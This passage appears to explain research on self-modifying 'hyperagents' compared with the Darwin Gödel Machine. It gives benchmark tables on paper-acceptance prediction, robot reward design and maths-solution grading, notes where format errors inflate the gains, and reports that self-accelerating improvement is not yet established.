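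On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, with their score rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The researchers then tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on held-out tests.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
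|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant, but they did not need to be adapted by hand. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise from zero overstates what hyperagents learned about judging papers.

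Another experiment addresses the question He raised, whether a system gets better at making edits or only at selecting them. The researchers took hyperagents from these runs, froze the part that makes the edits, and gave them 50 iterations on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
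| The part that does the task | 0.10 |
| The part that makes the edits | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Selection alone can't explain this difference, because it worked the same way in every row. The experienced editors must have produced better candidates, or at least more candidates that worked. They had added features such as a record of each version's scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done. One such memory included a note that a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and the next edit was meant to correct this. But the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so some of the gain may come from editors that had learned to fix such problems quickly.

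The head start also mattered less in longer runs. After 200 iterations, during which the editing part could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.
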